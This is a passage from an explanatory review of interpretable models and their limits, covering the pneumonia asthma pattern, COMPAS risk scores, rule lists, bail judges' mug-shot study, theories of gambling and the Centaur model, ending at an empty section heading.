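The asthma curve has only two points, one for patients with asthma and one for those without. GA2M learned a negative value for asthma, just as the models of the 1990s had. If that value were −0.3, the same patient with asthma would have a score of −1.15 and a predicted risk of 24 percent. Without changing any other term, an editor could bring the risk back to 30 percent by setting the asthma term to zero, or raise it to 37 percent by setting the term to +0.3.

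Choosing the new value is much harder. The dataset contains only hospital patients, so it can't show how many people with asthma would die at home. Sending some of them home at random to find out would be unethical, so the value has to come from medical judgement.

Deleting the asthma feature and retraining might not remove the pattern. Other features, such as wheezing and the patient's number of diseases, carry some of the same information, so the retrained model could learn part of the effect through their curves. This is probably why Caruana advises keeping suspect features in the model, where an editor can find and correct them.

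In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database contained no values in that range. It stored a zero for the 91 percent of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing. Risk also rose suddenly at age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's insurance and habits. A reader can see such a jump but cannot tell from the curve alone whether it has a medical cause, reflects how the hospital kept its records, or is just noise.

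### True of the data, wrong as guidance

The asthma rule correctly described the patients in the data. The trouble is that an admissions decision depends on a different probability from the one the models estimated:

- **Estimated:** P(death | the patient's findings, the usual care)
- **Needed:** P(death | the patient's findings, treatment at home)

Cooper and colleagues knew about this gap in 1997. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption is reasonable for a healthy 20-year-old, but it fails for a patient whose risk is low because of the hospital care.

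Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because doctors had given those patients the same care. Penalizing missed deaths more heavily would not have solved it either, because the asthma patients had survived. Whether the rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the usual care.

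Suppose the pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern and someone had used TREPAN on it. A perfectly faithful tree would have reproduced the pattern in a form that a doctor could see and question. A tree that matched the network on most patients, but not all, might have left it out. If 5 percent of patients had asthma, rules that ignored asthma could still agree with the network on at least 95 percent of patients. Even a rule that does appear can be easy to miss, since the rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained 90 to 427 rules.

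Some doctors worry that readable rules will make people too confident. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports a small design study in which physicians saw several ways to explain an AI system that recommends ventilator settings. They unanimously rejected explanations in the form of rules. They feared that less experienced staff would learn clinically unproven rules from the system, and two of them wrote of "false security". The asthma rule is the kind of rule they feared staff would learn.

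The pneumonia case is weaker evidence about neural networks than its fame suggests, because nobody reported checking whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had, while Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. It very likely had, since logistic regression and GA2M both did. The researchers could have checked using only queries, by changing "asthma" from yes to no in patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk rose. But they only knew to check asthma because they had seen the pattern in a readable model, and the same check would not have shown them which other features to worry about.

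### Heart-disease rules written by language models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) compared trained models with rules written by two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a standard dataset of 303 heart patients and kept 61 for testing. They gave each language model the training data and asked once for a short list of rules. The study has no fidelity figures because the rules were written from the data, not extracted from a trained model.

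| Method | Correct out of 61 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 90.2% |
| Decision tree | 53 | 86.9% |
| Rules by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 80.3% |
| Rules by GPT-4o | 43 | 70.5% |

Alaswad and colleagues conclude that the trained models predict better and the written rules are easier to interpret. But an ordinary decision tree, which is also readable, got only two fewer patients right than the random forest. The comparison with the language models' rules is unreliable because the rules and the trained models cannot have been scored against the same answers. The published precision and recall figures imply that 29 of the 61 test patients had heart disease when the researchers scored the trained models, but 33 when they scored the rules.

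A more serious problem is that some of the rules themselves treat a warning sign of heart disease as a sign of health. One of GPT-4o's rules returns "no heart disease" when a patient's ST depression is above 2. ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, and a large one suggests that the heart is short of blood. Claude's rules contain a similar line with a threshold of 3.5. The labels in the researchers' copy of the data were most likely reversed, so that 1 meant healthy. The prompt had also instructed the language models not to use outside medical knowledge, which might have exposed the error.

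Readers can't detect this mistake from the 80 percent accuracy, but anyone who knows what ST depression is can find it in the printed rules. The paper still describes the rules as consistent with medical intuition. A doctor who followed them as printed would reassure some of the patients with the clearest signs of heart disease.

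## The secret COMPAS risk score and attempts to write it as rules

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that estimate how likely a person is to break the law again. American courts use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole (Rodà, 2025). Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. Outsiders who study COMPAS have only a file of past defendants and their scores. They cannot read its weights or query it with defendants of their choosing, whereas the pneumonia researchers could retrain their own models and change the inputs.

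### What the company has published

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) lists three types of COMPAS risk score: one for any new offence within two years, one for violent offences and one for misconduct before trial. Each recidivism score starts as a raw number, which the software converts to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum:

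violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, which combine the answers to several questions, such as whether the person was on probation at the time of the offence. The guide omits the weights and the way the answers combine. With those, a clerk could probably work out a score by hand. Unlike a neural network, COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it would be a readable model if the company published it.

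The company treats the weights as a trade secret. A patent protects an invention for 20 years, but Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains that a trade secret has no such time limit. The same article describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not know how much the question counted.

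In 2016, a defendant named Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge should not have used a secret COMPAS score in sentencing him. The court allowed the use of the score, partly because he knew which factors COMPAS considers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that he could not examine how much his answers affected the score, and that the court never addressed this.

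### ProPublica's analysis

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the main figures for 7,214 people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same for both groups, since similar proportions of high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended.

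Both were right. If one group reoffends more often than the other, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both measures of fairness, as an invented example with 100 people in each group illustrates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of those rated high risk, share who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Of those who do not reoffend, share rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |

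ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) also reported that, after adjusting for criminal history, age and sex, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score for future crime. Race is not an input to COMPAS, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes, so any such effect would have to come through other inputs.

The three attempts below all use ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made a processing error when building the two-year files. Results about who reoffended are therefore less reliable than results about the scores alone.

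### One model of the scores and another of the outcomes

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained two models on the same defendants. The first was a surrogate that predicted the COMPAS score, and the second predicted whether the person reoffended. Both were generalised additive models, which show each feature's effect as a readable curve and which Caruana had also used for pneumonia. The researchers could therefore subtract one model's curve for age from the other's. Where the difference was larger than chance would explain, COMPAS seemed to give a feature more or less weight than the outcomes justified.

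The researchers first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One was a formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a bulge in the clothing and 1 for sights or sounds of crime. The surrogate recovered these weights from 126,457 scored records with 40 features and gave the other features a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score, the researchers supplied 16 features, and the surrogate gave importance only to the eight that the police say they use.

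On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the number of prior offences and about most ages. They disagreed about the following groups:

- **Ages 18 and 19:** The surrogate gave these defendants low risk, while the outcome model gave them about the highest risk of any age.
- **Race:** The surrogate rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted.
- **Sex:** The surrogate rated women as riskier, and men as less risky, than the outcomes warranted.

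The result for teenagers rests on few people, since only 3 percent of the sample were aged 18 to 20. A bigger problem is that the surrogate was a poor copy of COMPAS. Its typical error (the root mean square error) was 2.0 points on the ten-point scale. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, giving everyone the average would produce an error of about 2.9. A random forest did no better than the curves, and adding 3,000 more scored defendants reduced the error only to 1.98. These results suggest that the file lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses.

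Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses employment, which helps to predict reoffending, but the file does not record it, both models should make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. The test cannot detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to reoffending.

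Missing inputs make the result about race hard to interpret. For example, a score might ignore race but add 2 points for anyone without a steady job. If 60 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants lack one, their average scores differ by 0.6 points. A surrogate fitted to data that records race but not employment will attribute those 0.6 points to race. This correctly describes who gets higher scores, but not how the formula works. Tan and colleagues included race deliberately, to detect bias even in scores that do not use it.

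### Reconstructing the effect of age

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018, revised for journal publication in 2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to work around the missing inputs. According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower a score, and everything else can only raise it. For each age, the lowest raw score in the file should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age, with no other risk factors. The lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age should then show the effect of age alone, even though the researchers cannot see most of the questionnaire.

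If the published formula is literally correct, this edge is a straight line. It turned out to be curved. After removing fewer than ten people whose recorded ages seemed wrong, Rudin and colleagues fitted three line segments to 100 defendants with no known criminal history:

| Age | Estimated contribution to the raw general score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.26 | −0.056 × age − 0.179 |
| 33.26 to 50.02 | −0.032 × age − 0.963 |
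| Over 50.02 | −0.021 × age − 1.541 |

By this estimate, ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, while ageing from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.24.

The method requires at least one person at nearly every age to have the lowest possible value on every subscale. The researchers could not check this for employment and education or for drug use, because they had none of the 22 questions behind those subscales. If almost every 18-year-old scores badly on employment, the edge is too high at that age, and the curve looks steeper than the real age term.

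The company's reply makes a curve more likely but does not confirm these numbers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the company as saying that the formula in the guide was an "informal description" and that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. They respond that practitioners and reporters could easily take a printed equation literally.

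Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age term and tried to predict the rest of the score. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. The company objected that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. Their original suggestion that it matters little is therefore doubtful.

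They also tested whether a defendant's race helped to predict the remainder. With their best model, knowing race reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506, and they concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. But even a meaningful difference between groups can improve prediction only slightly. An average gap of roughly 0.2 points between two equally large groups would produce an improvement of about this size. For a defendant under 33, a difference of three or four years in age changes the score by the same amount.

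Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's adjusted result is invalid because it relied on a wrong assumption about age. In the 2018 version, they say ProPublica assumed a straight line, while in the 2020 version they say only that it assumed "a specific form for age". If the form is wrong, some of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race, because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. This is a good reason to distrust the 45 percent figure, but it doesn't show that the true effect of race is zero.

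Age also accounts for part of the gap in error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts rearrest only for people aged 24 or under. Among people who were not rearrested, it wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones, a smaller gap than COMPAS had.

### Three rules in place of the score

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did not try to describe COMPAS. They asked whether a short list of rules, learned directly from the outcomes, could predict rearrest as well. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

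share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5 percent of the cases to be worth including. Unlike TREPAN, CORELS can prove that no better result exists, because it can rule out whole families of lists at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and the first three rules of another list misclassify 34 percent of all cases. Those three rules alone give a score of 0.340 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, which is worse than 0.350. Any longer list that starts with them makes the same mistakes and has more rules, so the program can discard every such list without examining it.

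On the Broward data, CORELS chose from 122 possible conditions. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years, but CORELS found the best list and proved it optimal in about a minute. The proof covers only lists built from those conditions, with that penalty, on the training data, so it does not guarantee that the list is the best predictor for new defendants.

Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 defendants into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. This list is typical of the results:

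1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

A 19-year-old man with no prior offences meets the first condition, so the list predicts rearrest regardless of the other rules. A 45-year-old woman with three prior offences fails the first two conditions because of her age and the third because it requires more than three prior offences. The list therefore predicts no rearrest for her, but it would predict rearrest if she had one more prior offence.

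The lists predicted correctly for an average of 66.5 percent of the test defendants, and COMPAS did so for 66.0 percent, counting its medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest. The difference is well within the variation between test groups. Random forests and the other methods tested did about equally well, so all of them were wrong about roughly one defendant in three.

The list can be about as accurate as COMPAS without describing how COMPAS works. With these error rates, its fidelity to the score could be as low as 32.5 percent. The list does not explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant an 8.

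Like COMPAS, the list also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. CORELS never selected a rule about race, even when the researchers allowed it to, but the Black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences than the white defendants, with an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6.

When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS produced a list with comparable accuracy that predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. The 19-year-old man now gets the opposite prediction. Rule lists can be about equally accurate and still give different predictions for the same person, so somebody has to justify the choice between them. Angelino and colleagues say they do not advocate using these particular lists.

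### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, while one that matches it in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent. The person affected cannot tell whether their case is one of those. Even an explanation that matches every output may use different features from the model. For example, one that relies on race could closely imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history, and would then give defendants a false reason for their scores.

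The argument is persuasive when an institution is choosing a model. It is less persuasive for a journalist or a defendant, who has to deal with whatever model the court has already bought. Rudin herself mentions a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She says even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed this fault. An imperfect surrogate can help find problems, as long as nobody presents it to a defendant as the reason for a decision.

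Rudin also argues that judges cannot sensibly combine a secret score with other information. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, so a man in the Broward data who was charged with kidnapping but had no prior offences received a score of 1. A judge who does not know about this omission might assume the score already reflects the kidnapping.

Typing errors are less likely to affect the risk scores than her argument suggests. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error. But most of the questions concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score's subscales use at most 26 questions. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in those is about 23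 percent, which is still high for a score that can affect a prison sentence.

### Accuracy and trade secrets

Rudin calls the usual defence of opaque models, that they predict better, a myth for data with a modest number of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences, and the COMPAS results support her. She accepts that deep learning has made major gains on images, though she thinks researchers can often make such models partly readable without losing accuracy. Tan and colleagues found that a random forest predicted weapons in police stops with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for their curves, but the difference was within the margin of error. Opaque models are sometimes clearly more accurate, as Craven's networks were on the tasks he chose, so an institution has to test both kinds of model on its own problem.

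Rudin proposes two possible laws to make this happen. The first would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well, though she concedes that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems. The second, weaker law would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are, which would show how much accuracy, if any, the public gets in return for the secrecy.

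When other researchers found that two facts about a defendant predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied that this confirmed the quality of its score. It also suspected that the researchers had tested their formula on the same data they used to build it. That objection does not apply to CORELS, which was tested on defendants left out of its training data, although all the defendants came from one county. Equivant is right that the results do not show COMPAS to be unusually inaccurate. But if a free list of three rules predicts reoffending as well, the accuracy of COMPAS cannot justify keeping it secret.

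The company also says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic, but that does not help defendants. Wisconsin's presentence reports must state that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how the factors are weighed.

Secrecy gives companies a reason to invest in research, but Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model instead. Secrecy may also prevent people from gaming a score, though a defendant cannot change his age or past arrests, and he can lie on a questionnaire about his job prospects without knowing the weights.

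In 2020, Rudin and colleagues reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. As of October 2026, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* still describes the weights as undisclosed. Agencies continue to evaluate COMPAS for other purposes. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* uses four years of records from a New Mexico jail to study its accuracy and reliability. It notes that earlier studies had mostly tested predictions of reoffending after release, not of misconduct in custody, the kind of score that counted against Rodríguez.

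## Rules of human decisions found with predictive models: bail judges and gambles

Unlike COMPAS, which has a secret formula, a judge who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail has no formula to consult, and may be no better at explaining the decision than the plant pathologists were at describing their diagnoses. Researchers can instead train a model on past decisions and study the model, as the bank could with its loan officers' approvals. But the model learns whatever predicts the decisions, which may not be what the decision-maker used. As with race in the surrogate for COMPAS, a feature may predict a decision only because it is correlated with something missing from the data.

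### Predicting judges' decisions from photographs

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results for another 9,604, in which judges detained 23.3 percent of defendants. To avoid tuning their models to the remaining 19,009 cases, they left those untouched until a journal had accepted the article. The main findings also held on these cases.

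One model used the defendant's charge, prior record, age and sex. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mug shot, the photograph taken after an arrest. Together the models had an AUC of 0.780, while the network alone scored 0.625. Since guessing scores 0.5, the face accounts for this share of the predictable signal:

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6 percent

The share is smaller when measured by R², the proportion of the variation in decisions that a model explains. R² was 0.11 for both models together and 0.03, or 27 percent of that, for the face alone.

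These shares do not show how much the photograph adds to the records, because the two contain some of the same information, such as the defendant's sex. Most of the variation in decisions also remained unexplained. Even so, the face predicted a surprising amount for a decision that by law should depend on the risk of flight or rearrest. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

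The network's predictions might have reflected only known prejudices. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the faces for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other people guessed which of two photographed defendants the judge had detained, and they were right only 51.4 percent of the time. These ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. After the researchers controlled for them, the network's prediction kept almost 90 percent of its weight in explaining the judges' decisions. The predictions therefore also depended on something else in the photographs, which nobody had yet identified.

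### Altering a face to change the prediction

Comparing real photographs does not help much, because any two faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in what mattered to the network:

1. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real mug shots. The first learns to produce realistic faces, and each face corresponds to a point in a space where nearby points give similar faces.
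2. Starting from a random point, they calculated which small move would raise the predicted chance of detention fastest, made that move and repeated the process. Changing the pixels directly would usually have produced something that no longer looked like a face. In one example, the prediction rose from 13 to 41 percent.
3. They showed the pairs to paid participants, who guessed which face had the higher prediction, learned the right answer and finally described the difference.
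4. They had other people rate real mug shots for the feature the participants had named, and tested whether the ratings predicted the judges' decisions.

To avoid reading their own ideas into the images, as people do with inkblots, the researchers did not name the features themselves. They first tried the procedure on a network that predicted age. Participants picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

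With the detention network, 54 participants did little better than guessing at first but were right 67 percent of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40 percent of them said the difference was how well groomed the person looked. The researchers then trained a new network on detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and generated new faces. This time, about 22 percent of the comments described a wider or fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often.

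| Feature | Gap in detention between top and bottom quarters | Fall in detention per standard deviation | Same, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 5.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Heavy-faced | 7.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |

Controlling for the other facial features, demographics and human guesses barely changes the result for heavy faces, but it halves the result for grooming, which is then no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The grooming ratings were noisy, so the true association could be somewhat stronger. Even so, the two features together explain only 0.6 percent of the variation in judges' decisions. Combined with all the known features, they explain 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network learned is still unexplained.

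### Whether the judges used these features

A judge also hears the police account and sometimes hears from the defendant's family. A defendant with supportive relatives might look tidier in the photograph and also have someone in court to speak for him. Grooming would then predict release even if the judge ignored it.

The study's definition of detention creates another problem. It counts defendants as released only if they went free without bail or paid their bail within three days of arrest. If a judge set the same bail for two people and only one could pay, the data would record that person as released and the other as detained. Grooming may well be correlated with wealth. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the defendants' socioeconomic status from the photographs, and both features still predicted detention after they controlled for these ratings, but a stranger's impression of a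 photograph is a poor measure of whether someone can pay bail.

The face might also indicate a real risk of rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated how strongly it would have to predict rearrest for risk alone to explain its link with detention. Among released defendants, the relationship was about half that strong. Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have been rearrested if released, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors. The calculation makes risk an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out ability to pay.

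An experiment provides better evidence. The researchers invented cases, each with a charge, a prior record and an artificial face, and randomly varied how well-groomed or heavy some of the faces looked. Participants acting as judges were more likely to detain defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Looking less groomed had the same effect as moving up 4 percentiles in predicted rearrest risk, and looking less heavy-faced had the same effect as moving up 6. Money and family cannot explain this result because the researchers assigned the faces at random. The experiment shows that appearance can influence such a choice, but the participants were not judges and knew very little else about each case. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether real judges respond in the same way. They suggest testing this by, for example, varying the size of the screen on which a judge sees the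 defendant.

They also asked 15 employees of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. None of them mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. Yet when the employees guessed from photographs which defendants the judges had detained, their guesses predicted the decisions about as well as the network did. In this small sample of 360 forecasts, the guesses and the network each explained about 1.7 percent of the variation, and together they explained 3.4 percent. If both had relied on the same cues, combining them would have added little. The guesses and the network were therefore based on almost unrelated information, and their accuracy doesn't show which of it, if any, the judges used.

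### Theories of gambling and how much they miss

Choices between gambles are easier to study because a model can receive everything the participant saw. Psychologists and economists also have readable theories of these choices to improve on. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected online choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset contained.

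Suppose gamble A pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, while B pays $45 for certain. The main theories value a gamble by adding up its possible payoffs *x*, weighted by their probabilities *p*:

- **Expected value:** Σ *xp*. A is worth 50 and B is worth 45, so people should choose A.
- **Expected utility:** Σ *u*(*x*)*p*, where the curve *u* gives the subjective value of money. If *u* is the square root, A is worth 5 and B is worth 6.7, so people should choose B.
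- **Prospect theory:** Σ *u*(*x*)π(*p*), where a second curve, π, gives the subjective weight of each probability. It usually gives small probabilities too much weight, and *u* usually gives losses more weight than equal gains.

Peterson and colleagues kept these formulas but used neural networks to learn the best curves from the data. A reader can still inspect the learned curves. The team also trained an unconstrained network, which took all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and predicted the share of people who would choose each one.

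| Model | Pairs for which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The network shows that at least 84.81 percent is attainable. Prospect theory falls short of that by about 240 of the 9,831 pairs. This gap comes largely from its assumption that people value each gamble separately, since letting the value of one gamble depend on the other produced the largest improvement.

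### Scientific regret minimisation

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes improving a theory by studying the cases where its predictions differ most from those of a flexible network, rather than from the data. In a large dataset, many of the largest differences between a theory's predictions and the data are noise. Comparing the theory with the network is meant to pick out the errors it could have avoided.

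Let *f*(*x*) be the true pattern, *g*(*x*) the theory's prediction and *y* the observed result, which contains random noise with variance σ². The average squared error against the data is then

E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ²

The researcher wants to know the first term, but the second term, the noise, can hide it. Comparing the theory with a network removes the noise but adds the network's own error. That error shrinks as the dataset grows, so the comparison is worthwhile with enough data.

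Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. Their readable model gave each kind of person or animal a value, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Here are two of the dilemmas, with the percentage of people who would kill the human side:

| Dilemma | People | Readable model | Network | Model's error against people | Model's error against network |
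|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans or four animals | 99.4 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| A human crossing illegally or an animal crossing legally | 30.1 | 69.9 | 27.2 | 39.8 | 42.7 |

The figure of 99.4 percent for the first dilemma is probably a fault in the data, but it makes the dilemma look like the model's worst failure when the model is judged against people's answers. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent of people chose to kill the humans, and the 99.4 percent comes from 649 answers, too many for chance to explain the difference. The network had learned from the similar dilemmas and did not reproduce the 99.4 percent figure.

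The readable model really did fail on the second dilemma, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals. A later comparison showed that the rule needed an exception for criminals. After four rounds of changes, the readable model predicted 76.8 percent of choices, up from 75.6 percent and equal to the network.

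They then tested the exception in a new experiment, varying who stood opposite a dog. Participants saved criminals between 11 and 28 percent less often than other people. This result is stronger evidence than the improved fit, because the researchers changed the feature themselves and saw the choices change.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a similar approach by Fudenberg and Liang, who studied the games in which a learning algorithm predicted people's moves correctly and the best economic model did not.

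### A better theory of gambles, or of online participants

Peterson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for gambles. The gaps were largest when the choice was between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble, and when one gamble was "dominated", meaning that all of its outcomes were worse than every outcome of the other.

Their new model, a mixture of theories, has two curves for the value of money and two for probability. One money curve treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve leaves the stated probabilities unchanged, while the other exaggerates small ones. The model blends the curves differently for each pair of gambles, but when one gamble dominates the other, it predicts a fixed chance that people will choose the worse one. It predicted the majority's choice for 84.15 percent of pairs, almost as many as the unconstrained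 network.

The mixture is not quite a set of explicit rules, because two neural networks control how the curves are blended, and a person who has read every curve still can't tell which one will apply. Peterson and colleagues could identify only which properties of the gambles best predict the blend, such as the largest and smallest payoffs.

The data are also averages across people. If 60 percent choose A, everyone may be unsure, or 60 percent may be certain of A and the rest certain of B. When the researchers adjusted the mixture to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory, so it also describes individuals modestly better.

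A more serious objection is that the online participants chose differently from people in laboratories. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the online choices with those of 446 people in laboratory experiments. A network trained on the laboratory data had a typical error of 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but 17 points on the online ones. The online participants' choices were closer to an even split, especially when one gamble was clearly better. When Thomas and colleagues assumed that some online participants were guessing and the rest were choosing less consistently, the error fell to 12 points, close to the 11 points of a network trained on the online choices.

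Scientific regret minimisation cannot remove this kind of noise. If a steady share of participants guess, the choices will move predictably towards an even split, and the network will learn this shift. A researcher who compares a theory with that network will then add a rule to reproduce it. The fixed chance of choosing a dominated gamble may be partly such a rule. If so, it describes people clicking quickly through an online survey as well as people weighing up gambles.

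### Centaur

This method normally requires training a new network for each experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained one model for many experiments. They fine-tuned a large language model on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

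Centaur has 70 billion weights, so it is even harder to interpret than the networks that predicted the choices of judges and gamblers. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues object that it can predict people's choices without working as people do. In their tests, it could recall 256 digits in a memory task, while people usually manage about seven, so it does not predict well because it shares the limits of human memory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses Centaur as part of a wider argument about the limits of prediction as explanation.

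Even if the criticism is right and Centaur is not a theory of the mind, it can still be used to find errors in one. In an example from the *Nature* paper, participants chose between two products rated by several experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model to generate a rule from the data: choose the product with more positive ratings, and in a tie follow the most reliable expert. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A revised rule, which weighs the number of positive ratings against the best expert's opinion, fitted the choices about as well as Centaur and remained readable. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates this process by having a language model revise the rule.

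This is a reasonable answer to the critics as long as Centaur's role ends there. The revised rule still needs its own test, since Centaur may predict a choice from a regularity unrelated to how people made that choice.

### Short programs for human and animal choices

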